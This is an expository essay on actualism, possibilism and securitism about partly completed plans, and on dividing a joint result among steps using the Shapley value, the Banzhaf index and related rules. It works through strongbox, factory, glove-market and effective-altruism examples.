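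The standard objection is that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Under actualism, Procrastinate has no duty to accept because he is the sort of person who would neglect the work. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

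Actualism also seems to imply conflicting obligations. Accepting and writing is better than any other complete course of action, so Procrastinate ought to do that, but he also ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter accept both claims, because the first compares complete courses of action and the second compares only accepting with declining. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review after accepting. If he did accept and write it, it would be false that he ought to have declined, so he would have violated no obligation.

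A drawback of this answer is that Jackson and Pargetter have to reject the principle that someone who ought to do A and B together ought to do A. Goldman's early version of actualism avoids conflict with the principle by denying that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, but that makes it even easier for him to escape the obligation.

### Possibilism

According to possibilism, people ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over the rest of their lives, even if they wouldn't complete the series. On this view, Procrastinate ought to accept, because he can accept and then write the review.

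In the strongbox example, possibilism in effect sets p to 1 as long as buying the code is up to the person, so the key counts as the first part of a plan worth 40. On this view, the person should judge the key by what they can do with it, whether or not they believe they will buy the code.

The main argument for possibilism is that obligations depend on what people control. Procrastinate controls both whether he accepts and whether he writes, so his laziness is a fault that doesn't excuse him. Possibilism also keeps the principle that Jackson and Pargetter reject.

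The standard objection is that someone who acts on a possibilist obligation may bring about the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to write it.

Critics add that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise him to decline. Fred Feldman answers that advisers also have to do the best they can, which sometimes means giving false advice. Suppose a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. An adviser should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. This explains the friend's advice, but it is less helpful when Procrastinate is deciding for himself, because he would have to act on advice he knew to be false.

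### Securitism

Goldman later described a case that suggests a position between these two. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. Her options, from best to worst, are:

1. stay in the lane and don't accelerate
2. change lanes and accelerate
3. change lanes and don't accelerate
4. stay in the lane and accelerate, which means hitting the truck

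A driver behind a truck is going to change lanes without accelerating. Given that she won't accelerate, it would be better to stay in her lane, and given that she will change lanes, it would be better to accelerate. But if she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the truck. The mistake is to treat one of her choices as fixed when deciding about the other, since she controls both.

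Under Douglas Portmore's securitism (2011), a first step is permissible if it belongs to one of the best courses of action that the person can now secure. Roughly, a person can secure a course if they would carry it out given the right present intentions, along with beliefs and desires that they may permissibly have. This excludes courses that depend on impermissible beliefs or desires. For example, suppose a man will eat a healthy dinner tonight only if he comes to believe, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Securitism doesn't require him to eat it, because he has no obligation to form that belief.

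Securitism and actualism both imply that Procrastinate should decline if no intention he could form today would lead him to write the review. But suppose that if he accepted, he would be making a deliberately false promise, although he would write the review if he sincerely decided to. Simple actualism still implies that he should decline, while securitism implies that he should accept and sincerely decide to write the review.

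The same difference appears in the strongbox example. Suppose p is 0.1 as things stand. In the first case below, no intention the person could form now would raise p. In the second, a firm intention would raise it to 0.7, but the person isn't going to form one.

| View | p used | Worth of the key, first case | Worth of the key, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | what it actually is | −5 | −5 |
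| Possibilism | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Securitism | the highest the person can secure now | −5 | 25 |

The main attraction of securitism is that agents can treat their own future failures that they can't now prevent like failures by somebody else, but can't use a present bad intention as an excuse. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, objects that it demands far more of virtuous people than of vicious ones, because someone whose intentions are reliable has to carry out the whole plan, while someone who breaks every resolution doesn't.

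Jacob Ross raises another problem for securitism. Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers will corrupt it. The best she can secure now is that in five years she will kill one person rather than two. When the time comes, she will still be able to refrain from killing anyone. Securitism therefore permits the killing when she considers it five years in advance but forbids it at the time.

### Must it be possible to do everything one ought to do?

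Benjamin Kiesewetter defends possibilism by considering what "ought" means when people decide what to do. In an example he takes from John Broome, you ought to see your doctor today, which requires taking the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would sit at home feeling anxious and never go to the doctor, which would be worse than going to work.

Kiesewetter defends a version of Necessary Means Transmission about what one ought to do, which implies that you ought to take the day off. Most actualists say that you ought to see the doctor but also ought to go to work, and you can't do both. This violates joint satisfiability, the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you can do both. Kiesewetter (2018), in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, argues for joint satisfiability roughly as follows:

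1. Believing the truth about what you can do and ought to do never makes you irrational.
2. It is irrational to believe that you ought to do something and not intend to do it.
3. It is irrational to intend two acts that you believe you can't do together.
4. So if you believe that you ought to do each of two acts and that you can't do both, these beliefs make you irrational.
5. Therefore the beliefs in step 4 can't all be true.

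The argument shows at most that you can't have both obligations. To show that you ought to take the day off, Kiesewetter argues that the best explanation of joint satisfiability is the principle that a reason for an act is an equally strong reason against any alternative incompatible with it. Going to work is incompatible with seeing the doctor, so your reasons to see the doctor are also reasons not to go to work.

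In *Transmission Failures*, White rejects both arguments. He replies to the first that the conflict exists only because you are already irrational. If you formed a stable and effective intention to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that you ought to go to work. Rationality therefore never requires you to intend both acts. White concludes that two obligations can conflict if one of them exists only because you won't fulfil the other.

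Kiesewetter answers that a belief can be a response to one mistake and the source of another. Until you intend to see the doctor, you still believe you ought to do two incompatible things, and you can't respond rationally to both beliefs. White describes a way out, but Kiesewetter's argument still applies to a person who hasn't taken it.

White's objection to the principle about reasons is more successful. Suppose that w, x, y and z are equally good ways of reaching an end, and that w, x and y can be combined with one another but z can't be combined with any of them. Under the principle, you have three reasons against z and only one against each of the others, so you ought not to choose z, even though it is just as good. Kiesewetter agrees that this conclusion is absurd, but he thinks it depends on counting the same reason several times. He also restricts the principle to reasons that you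 can't ignore without losing something. This excludes the reason to buy a concert ticket at one of two equally good counters, because you can use the other counter.

Kiesewetter also has to explain why going to work seems sensible for someone who won't see the doctor. He proposes that you ought to either see the doctor or go to work. White finds this explanation empty, because you could equally say that you ought to either see the doctor or wear a tinfoil hat, since seeing the doctor would satisfy that too. Kiesewetter replies that the obligation to see the doctor or go to work matters more than the obligation to see the doctor, because violating it has worse results. This distinguishes going to work from wearing the hat, but on his view you still ought not to go to work, even if you are certain to waste the day at home.

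### What an intention adds

All three views leave open what someone who can influence p should do about it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. It is part of a plan, and it tends to persist unless the person has cause to reconsider. It also leads the person to look for means and rule out conflicting options. Someone who intends to buy the code may set aside the money and turn down other engagements for that afternoon, which makes buying the code more likely.

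If the intention raises p from 0.1 to 0.7, the value of the key rises from −5 to 25. The prize is still worth 60, so the intention raises the chance of reaching the end without making the end any better. This bears on White's worry, in his account of instrumental reasons, that people could create reasons simply by choosing an end.

An agent can rely on an intention to the extent that there is evidence the agent will carry it out. If someone has carried out about seven in ten similar intentions, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate, and feeling determined does not justify raising it to 1. The person should also compare the plan with the alternatives before adopting it, since an afternoon's work that pays 30 would be better than a plan worth 25.

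Kiesewetter holds that nobody can intend an act they know they won't perform. Vessel also doubts that Procrastinate could sincerely intend to write a review he knows he won't write, although Portmore thinks a sufficiently irrational person could. If Kiesewetter is right, a person who knows that p is 0 can't make the plan worthwhile by intending to finish it unless they first get some evidence that they might succeed.

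An agent can get such evidence by changing the situation. Suppose that, for a fee of 5, a friend will check that the person buys the code, and that this raises p from 0.1 to 0.7. The plan is then worth 25 − 5 = 20, although paying the friend achieves nothing by itself. This purchase is hard to justify under possibilism, which already sets p to 1, so the fee only reduces the plan's value from 40 to 35.

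Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson make a similar point with an example. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight and give to charity tomorrow. The two plans would be equally good, but Andy will give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, while actualism requires him to read Singer, so in this case possibilism is the view that excuses his bad character.

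### Half-finished plans and the second best

The chance of finishing that justifies a first step depends on how bad it is to stop halfway. Starting is better than not starting if

p > (not starting − stopping halfway) / (finishing − stopping halfway)

where each phrase stands for the value of that outcome. For the strongbox this gives 10/50 = 0.2. If the shop would refund an unused key, stopping halfway would cost nothing, and any chance of buying the code would be enough.

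Other plans require much more confidence. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, describe Alice, who is invited to her former partner's wedding. Attending and staying sober is worth 20, attending and getting drunk is worth −20, and declining and working on a paper is worth 15. In their example, she would get drunk if she attended. If we instead give her a probability p of staying sober, attending is worth 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20, which is better than declining only if p is above 0.875.

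Economists have a general result about plans of this kind. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) shows that if one of these conditions can't hold, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, and meeting one more can even make things worse.

Suppose a factory is the only seller of a product. Each unit costs 1 to make and causes 8 of pollution damage to the neighbours. Five buyers each want one unit, which they value at 15, 11, 8, 4 and 2. The factory makes the most profit by charging everyone 8, so it sells three units. The total value is what those units are worth to their buyers, minus the costs of production and pollution: 34 − 3 − 24 = 7.

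The ideal outcome requires both competition, which brings the price down to the seller's cost, and a tax of 8 per unit, which makes the seller pay for the pollution. The tax revenue isn't a gain or a loss overall, because it only moves money between parties.

| Policy | Price | Units sold | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 8 | 3 | 34 − 3 − 24 = 7 |
| competition only | 1 | 5 | 40 − 5 − 40 = −5 |
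| tax only | 15 | 1 | 15 − 1 − 8 = 6 |
| both | 9 | 2 | 26 − 2 − 16 = 8 |

Competition and the tax each make things worse alone, but together they make things better. They are complementary steps, with an interaction term of 8 − (−5) − 6 + 7 = 14. Competition alone lowers the price and so increases pollution. The tax alone raises a price that is already too high, and the factory then sells to only one buyer.

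An official who can introduce competition but has no influence over the tax should not introduce competition if the tax will never come. Actualists, possibilists and securitists can all agree about this, because the tax isn't up to the official. They disagree about an official who could introduce both policies but would stop after introducing competition. Actualists say this official should not start, possibilists say the official must start, and securitists say it depends on whether the official can now form an intention that would lead to the tax as well.

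## How can a joint result be divided among the steps?

Suppose a person used the key and the code to open the strongbox and took the prize of 60. Dividing the result means giving each step a share so that the shares add up to 60. Whether those shares should guide a later choice or measure causal responsibility is a separate question.

### Why marginal contributions don't add up

The obvious share for a step is its marginal contribution. The loss from removing a step equals what it adds when it comes last. In the earlier examples, these losses added up to 120 or 0. The table compares them with what each step adds when it comes first.

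| Steps taken | Added if first | Sum | Added if last | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and C | K 0, C 0 | 0 | K 60, C 60 | 120 |
| K, C and L | K 0, C 0, L 60 | 60 | K 0, C 0, L 0 | 0 |

The amount to divide is 60 in both rows. Only one sum is correct, and that is a coincidence, since a second locksmith would raise it to 120.

For two steps, A and B, the last-in contributions add up to [v(AB) − v(B)] + [v(AB) − v(A)]. Subtracting the amount to divide, v(AB) − v(nothing), leaves the interaction term. Last-in contributions therefore add up to too much for complements and too little for substitutes. First-in contributions are off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

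### The same problem in the theory of wages

Economists met this problem when they tried to explain how the value of a product is divided among labour, land and capital, which they call factors of production. In *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894), Wicksteed proposed that each unit of a factor earns what a small increase in that factor would add to the product, with the other factors held constant. The unit's owner can insist on this much by threatening to withdraw it. Wicksteed then asked whether these payments add up to exactly the whole product.

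His proof that they do assumes constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying every factor by some number multiplies the product by the same number. HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* explains that the result is an application of Euler's theorem. If multiplying all factors by m multiplies the product P by m to the power r, then for two factors in amounts x and y

x × (marginal product of x) + y × (marginal product of y) = r × P

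The payments add up to the product when r is 1. For example, if x workers on y acres produce 10√(xy), four workers on nine acres produce 60. The marginal product is 7.5 for a worker and 3⅓ for an acre, so the payments are 4 × 7.5 = 30 for the workers and 9 × 3⅓ = 30 for the land.

Complementary steps violate this condition. If there is no locksmith, and k and c are the independent chances of having the key and the code, the expected prize is 60kc. Doubling both chances quadruples the expected prize, so r is 2. When both steps are certain, the marginal payments therefore add up to 2 × 60 = 120. With five necessary steps, they would add up to five times the prize, which is the "500% causality" of Rothman's lamp.

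According to the foreword to the 1932 reprint of Wicksteed's essay, he became dissatisfied with his proof, partly because of criticism from Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. He distanced his later views from the assumption of constant returns but never withdrew the claim that the payments add up to the total product.

According to *Economic essays*, the economists Hobson and Adriance objected that the output credited to the last worker comes from the cooperation of all the workers and their equipment, so separating individual contributions would count some output twice. In the book's view, Wicksteed disproved this mathematically. His proof answers the charge of double counting wherever returns are constant. But it doesn't show that the last worker alone produced the credited output, because payments can add up to the total output even if each depends on cooperation.

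### The Shapley value

If the steps join one at a time in a single order, their marginal contributions always add up to the full result, because each one starts where the previous one ended. If the key comes first, K adds 0 and C adds 60. If the code comes first, C adds 0 and K adds 60. The only problem is that the order determines which step gets the 60.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this problem in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) by averaging over all the orders. The Shapley value of step i in a plan with n steps is

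φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(P and i) − v(P)

where P is the set of steps that come before i in the order. The key and the code each add 0 in one order and 60 in the other, so each gets 30.

*The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022) also gives an equivalent formula that uses sets instead of orders:

φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

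where s is the number of steps in S. The weight is the chance that exactly the steps in S come before i in a random order. There are s! ways to arrange the steps before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

If the person has taken K, C and L, there are six orders.

| Order | K adds | C adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, C, L | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| K, L, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| C, K, L | 60 | 0 | 0 |
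| C, L, K | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| L, K, C | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| L, C, K | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The locksmith opens the box in four of the six orders, all except the two in which the key and the code both come first. The key opens it only when it comes after the code and before the locksmith.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, compares this rule with competitive wages, using the example of a landlord with a cornfield and landless peasants. Suppose there are two peasants, and the crop is worth 15 if one works and 60 if both do. If each peasant's wage equaled the last peasant's marginal contribution of 45, wages would total 90, more than the whole crop is worth. Under the Shapley value, the landlord gets 25, the average of the 0, 15 or 60 he adds when he comes first, second or third, and each peasant gets 17.5.

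The two methods differ even when wages leave something for the landlord. If one peasant could raise a crop worth 45 instead of 15, the wage would be 15 each, leaving the landlord 30. The Shapley value would give each peasant 12.5 and the landlord 35. The results differ because the Shapley value takes account of what every possible group could have produced, while the wage depends only on what the last peasant adds.

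Shapley also describes a market in gloves, in which a left and a right glove together are worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets two thirds of the dollar and the other two owners get one sixth each. These are the same proportions as 40, 10 and 10, because the Shapley value divides credit for opening the strongbox in the same way as credit for keeping it shut. Keeping it shut requires stopping the locksmith and removing either the key or the code, just as a pair of gloves requires the left glove and either of the right ones.

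In a competitive market with eight right gloves and seven left ones, the price of a right glove would fall to zero. The Shapley value still gives each owner of a right glove about 34 cents. Shapley defends this by pointing out that those owners could agree to keep two of their gloves off the market, which would make right gloves scarcer than left ones.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Averaging over orders may seem arbitrary, but Shapley showed that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

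- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the worth of the full set of steps.
- **Symmetry:** two steps get the same share if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- **Null player:** a step that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the same steps produce two results whose values add up, a step's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two results.

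The proof begins with the simplest kind of joint result, which has value d if all the steps in some set T are taken and no value otherwise. Steps outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. The steps in T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which add up to d by efficiency. If T has three members, each gets d/3, and no other division is possible.

Every table of worths is a sum of simple results like these. Their sizes are the interaction terms of Gevaert and Saeys, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends. Additivity then requires each step to get the sum of its shares of the dividends. The table adds these shares for the strongbox's three nonzero dividends.

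| Set | Dividend | K | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {L} | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| {K, C} | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| {K, C, L} | −60 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The proof needs all four axioms. Without the null player axiom, one could divide every result equally among all the steps, including watering a plant on the way to the box. Without symmetry, one could always use the same order and give the prize to the step at a particular place in it. Without additivity, one could divide the result equally among the steps that sometimes add something, giving K, C and L 20 each.

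Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as a principle of fairness. It is plausible if the box contains both money and jewellery, since one can divide each separately and add the shares. But the proof also applies it to the −60, which is a correction rather than a separate result that anyone could receive.

Later work shows that the Shapley value doesn't require additivity in this form. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, replace it with two conditions. A group must not be able to increase its total share by moving worth among its smaller groups, or by lowering its own worth. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms determine the shares in a particular game even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting that game's subgames, which are the tables of worths for smaller sets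 of its players. One can also replace additivity and the null player axiom with the single condition that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions.

### Doubts about the shares of 40, 10 and 10

The locksmith can open the box alone, yet gets only 40 of the 60. If the steps were people bargaining over the prize, the locksmith could refuse this offer and work alone. The owners of the key and the code could also refuse their joint offer of 20 and open the box together. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) defines the core as the set of divisions that no group can improve on by acting alone. The strongbox has an empty core because each side could demand the full 60, and meeting both demands would take 120. Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what people will agree to and the Shapley value as a view about what they ought to receive. The empty core matters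 less when the parties are steps in one person's plan, because steps can't refuse an offer.

A more serious difficulty for plans is that the shares depend on how one counts the steps. If getting the key and the code counts as one step, either that step or the locksmith is enough to open the box, so each gets 30. The locksmith's share falls from 40 to 30, although nothing about the box has changed. With no locksmith, splitting "get the key" into finding it and picking it up creates three necessary steps worth 20 each, so the code's share falls from 30 to 20.

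Weighted Shapley values are a partial remedy. They give up symmetry and divide each dividend in proportion to weights chosen in advance. If the key and the code each count as half a step, they get 15 each and the locksmith gets 30. But the axioms don't provide the weights, so whoever chooses them has to justify them.

### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, also averages marginal contributions, but it weights every set of other steps equally instead of every order. This amounts to assuming that each other step is present with probability one half, independently of the rest.

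The locksmith can be added to an empty set, the key alone, the code alone, or the key and code together. It adds 60 in each of the first three cases and 0 in the last, for an average of 45. The key adds 60 only when it joins the code alone, so its average is 60/4 = 15, and the code's is the same. The three averages add up to 75, not 60, so the index doesn't satisfy efficiency, though it satisfies the other three axioms.

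The extra 15 comes from how the index divides the dividends. It gives each member of a two-step set half of the dividend, which adds up to the whole, but it gives each member of a three-step set only a quarter, which adds up to three quarters. It therefore deducts 45 instead of the correct 60 for the overlap between the two ways of opening the box.

The gap can be very large for long plans. If ten steps are all necessary for a prize of 60, each step adds something to only one of the 512 possible sets of the other nine, the set that contains all nine. Each step therefore gets 60/512, or about 0.12, and all ten together get about 1.2. The Shapley value gives each step 6.

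Multiplying the strongbox figures by 60/75 gives 36, 12 and 12. This restores efficiency but breaks additivity, because applying the adjusted index to the three dividends separately and adding the results gives 40, 10 and 10 again. Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988) studies the wider family of rules that average marginal contributions using some set of probabilities, and shows how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the choice. The Banzhaf index is a reasonable measure of how often a step would make a difference if every combination of the others were equally likely, but it doesn't divide the prize.

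### Steps that must come in a fixed order

The Shapley value treats all orders as possible, but in many plans some steps must come before others. If the shop sells the code only to someone who already holds the key, for example, the key must come first. In 1992 Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed averaging only over the orders that can occur. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015) call the result the precedence Shapley value in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*.

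With only the key and the code, there is one permitted order. The key adds 0 and the code adds 60, so the code gets the entire prize. If the person also hires the locksmith, who can come at any time, there are three permitted orders: K, C, L; K, L, C; and L, K, C. The locksmith gets 40, the code gets 20 and the key gets 0.

Faigle and Kern's rule keeps efficiency and the null player axiom, and strengthens additivity slightly to linearity. It replaces symmetry with an axiom based on "hierarchical strength". The strength of a step within a set is the number of permitted orders in which it comes last among the steps in that set. If a result requires every step in a set, the rule divides the result among them in proportion to their strengths. The code always comes after the key, so the key has no strength in any set that contains both.

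Algaba and colleagues explain a zero share with the example of a manufacturer whose workers make a product that managers then sell. Making the product brings in no money by itself, so the workers are null players and the managers get everything. Algaba and colleagues also point out that a null player in this setting can still belong to a set with a positive dividend, which can't happen when every order is possible.

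This answer is acceptable for describing when value appeared in the actual sequence, but it is a poor way to divide credit for the result. The usual reason for giving a null player nothing is that the others could do equally well without it, but without the key there would have been no code and no prize. The permitted orders never include the code alone, so the averages leave out the case that shows the key is necessary.

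Alternatively, one can keep all the orders and build the restriction into the worths, by assigning each set the worth of the part of it that could have been carried out. The code alone then has a worth of 0, because nobody could have bought it without the key. The key and the code get 30 each, as before. Other economists use this approach for organisations where some members need others' permission to act.

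Fixed orders can also let irrelevant steps change the shares. Suppose the key and the code can come in either order, but the person also polishes the key, which contributes nothing and is possible only after getting it. The three permitted orders are: code, key, polish; key, code, polish; and key, polish, code. The key completes the pair only in the first, so it gets 20 and the code gets 40, instead of 30 each. Algaba and colleagues show that a longer chain of useless steps makes the effect worse. With eight such steps after the key, each possible only after the one before, the key's share falls to 6.

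They propose a rule that avoids this by counting only the orders of steps within the set whose dividend is being divided. Polishing, a useless step, then has no effect, and the key and the code again get 30 each. But if the code can only follow the key, the new rule still gives the code all 60 and the key nothing, even though the key is necessary.

A restriction on the order of joining can raise a share even when no particular step has to come first. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) includes a market with one left glove and two right ones, in which a pair is worth a dollar and the owner of the left glove may not join first. This owner gets the whole dollar instead of two thirds of it, because a right glove is always there when the left one arrives. The restriction raises the share only by removing the orders in which someone else completed the pair,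 and the left glove is no more useful than before.

All these rules assume that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. But if the code changes every night, getting the key today and the code tomorrow opens the box, while getting the code today and the key tomorrow leaves it shut. The table then needs a separate worth for each sequence. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* proposes a value for cases where worth depends on order and only some orders are possible.

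### Calculating the shares

The Shapley value is easy to calculate for three steps, but the work grows quickly. Ten steps have 1,024 subsets and 3,628,800 orders, twenty steps have more than a million subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. The formula based on subsets avoids listing every order, but it still requires the worth of every subset. For a real plan, finding each worth may require a separate experiment or an estimate of what would have happened. No exact method that works for every possible table of worths can avoid this exponential growth.

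The calculation is easier for plans with certain structures. If ten steps are all necessary and together sufficient, the table has a single dividend, and each step gets a tenth of it. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) covers games in which worths are calculated by multiplying numbers assigned to the players. For n players, its method needs roughly n² operations, up to a constant factor, rather than a number that doubles with each added player.

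In other cases, people estimate the shares by sampling. They draw an order at random, record what each step adds in that order, and repeat. The average for each step approaches its Shapley value. The estimated shares add up to the full result, because the contributions in every sampled order do.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much a step's contribution varies between orders. The key in the three-step strongbox adds 60 with a probability of 1/6 and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 22.4. After 100 random orders, the estimate of its share has a typical error of about 2.2, which is large compared with the true share of 10. After 10,000 orders, the error is about 0.22. Halving the error requires four times as many orders. Steps that help only in rare combinations are the hardest to estimate because they add nothing in most orders. *Computing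 the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) develops approximations and bounds on the value and applies them to an Italian programme for assessing research.

### Reporting the joint part separately

Even exact shares don't show how the steps work together. Three unrelated jobs that pay 40, 10 and 10 have the same Shapley values as the locksmith, the key and the code, although each job produces its share by itself and the key produces nothing alone.

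Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced a general interaction index that measures this joint part instead of dividing it. For a pair of steps, the index is a weighted average of their interaction term over the sets of other steps that might already be in place. The weights come from random orders, as they do for the Shapley value, except that the pair joins as a single unit. So in the three-step strongbox, the third step comes before the pair half the time.

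| Pair | Interaction without the third step | Interaction with the third step | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and C | +60 | 0 | +30 |
| K and L | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| C and L | 0 | −60 | −30 |

Every pair of the three unrelated jobs would have an index of zero. In the strongbox example, the positive index means that the key and the code are complements on average, and the negative ones mean that each is a substitute for the locksmith on average.

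The index for a pair also equals the share the pair would get as a single step, minus the share each member would get if the other were unavailable. If the key and the code counted as one step, the pair would split the prize equally with the locksmith and get 30. Each would get nothing without the other, so the index is 30 − 0 − 0 = 30.

The indices aren't meant to add up to the prize, so they can't replace the Shapley value when someone has to divide the 60. They are also averages. The +30 for the key and the code averages a situation in which each is useless without the other and one in which neither is any use. The dividends keep these situations apart but require more numbers. Ten steps form 45 pairs but 1,013 sets of two or more, each of which could have its own dividend.

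## Does a step's share tell anyone whether to take it?

A step's Shapley share is a poor guide to whether to take the step, because that decision depends on what the step would change. Comparing the share with the step's cost can lead someone to take a step they should skip, or to skip one they should take.

Suppose a person already has the code, there is no locksmith in town, and the key costs 40. Buying the key opens the box and leaves the person 60 − 40 = 20 better off. But the key's share is only 30, so someone who never paid more than a step's share wouldn't buy it. Now suppose the person has the code and has also hired the locksmith, and the key costs 5. If the person buys the key, its share will be 10, so the purchase looks profitable. But the locksmith will open the box anyway, so the person would lose the 5.

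A step is worth taking if it costs less than its marginal contribution to the other steps that will be in place, which is 60 in the first example and 0 in the second. The Shapley value averages such contributions, but it weights them by assuming the steps come in random order, not by evidence about which other steps will be in place. A share of 30 would be the right limit on cost for someone with an even chance of getting the code, but it is too low for someone who already has it.

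### Two funders who each pay for half

Marginal contributions can also mislead when several people rely on them at once. Suppose a project is worth 60, but neither half is of any use alone. Two funders each pay 50 for a different half, because each expects the other to pay and so reasons that its own half adds 60. Together they spend 100 and lose 40.

| | Second funder pays | Second funder doesn't pay |
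|---|---|---|
| First funder pays | −40 | −50 |
| First funder doesn't pay | −50 | 0 |

Both funders' arithmetic is correct. If one pays, the other raises the total from −50 to −40 by paying too. The total would reach 0 only if both changed their minds and didn't pay.

Parfit's unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) discusses a case with the same structure, taken from Donald Regan. Two people each choose A or B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done the best they could given what the other did, but together they could have done better. Parfit explains that your act is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do.

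If the funders deliberated together, they could therefore compare all four outcomes in the table and choose to fund neither half. They would also consider the total cost. If the halves cost 10 and 45, the project gains 60 − 55 = 5 and is worth funding, although 45 is more than 30, an equal share of the project's value. The funders could agree to pay 27.5 each.

Parfit thinks that people can often reach the best outcome without talking, because each can predict that the other will aim for it. In the funders' case, if the other funder will pay with probability q, paying adds 60q on average, which exceeds the cost of 50 only if q is above 5/6. If each funder thought the other had an even chance of paying, both would keep their money. Parfit admits that misleading evidence can lead both people to the second-best outcome, for example if a believable joker has told each of them that the other will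 choose A.

Once one funder has paid and can't get the money back, the other should pay too, since losing 40 is better than losing 50. Comparing the cost of 50 with a share of 30 correctly ruled out paying before anyone had paid, but it now leads to the wrong choice.

### The debate among effective altruists

Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They often measure a donation by its counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with the donation minus its value without it. Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that maximising one's Shapley value is a better aim.

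In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund project P, which costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so P looks better to each of them than a separate project, even though the two separate projects would produce 20 in total. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for a separate project, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

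Sempere also imagines twenty people who can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or do separate projects worth 10 each. The joint project gives each person a counterfactual impact of 100 but a Shapley value of 5. The separate projects produce 200 in total. He concludes that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar also maximise total value per dollar, and offers an informal proof.

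Philosophers had already criticised a simpler version of this idea. Parfit (1984) calls it the share-of-the-total view, on which the good each person does is an equal share of what the group achieves. In his First Rescue Mission, four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or save ten other people alone. The fifth person's share of the joint rescue would be 20 lives, so on this view they should join, and ten people die needlessly. In the Second Rescue Mission, all four people are needed to save a hundred lives, and one of them could instead save fifty alone. That person's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so on this view they should leave, and fifty fewer people are saved. Parfit concludes that people should compare the full consequences of their acts, even if several people then each count as saving the same hundred lives.

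*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a reply by the philosopher Toby Ord, who applied this criticism to Alice and Bob. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can now produce 15 by completing P or 10 by funding something else, but a simple use of Shapley values would lead her to choose the 10. Ord suggested treating people who have committed themselves as part of the environment, and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still "live". He would also treat Bob's decision as fixed if Bob hadn't yet paid but was sure to support P for family reasons.

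Sempere answered that this policy invites manipulation. If Bob knows that Alice will take his commitments as given, he can commit to his favourite charity early and draw her money away from a better one. Other participants added that large donors deal with each other repeatedly and adjust their budgets to each other's giving, so their decisions are rarely fixed. These points give Alice good reason to adopt a policy in advance or to negotiate, but 15 is still better than 10 if Bob has already paid and nobody's later behaviour depends on what she does.

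Sempere also recalculated the rescue missions, including in the table of worths what the person could do alone. In the First Rescue Mission, the fifth person's Shapley value is 28 if they save the other ten people and 26 if they join. In the Second, it is 62.5 for joining and 50 for leaving. Both answers are now correct, but comparing the total lives saved would have given the same advice. The full group's worth affects a person's share only in orders where that person comes last, which is one order in n. So if two options differ only in what the full group achieves, each person's share differs by 1/n of the difference in the total. In the Second Rescue Mission, the total differs by 50 lives and the share by 50/4 = 12.5.

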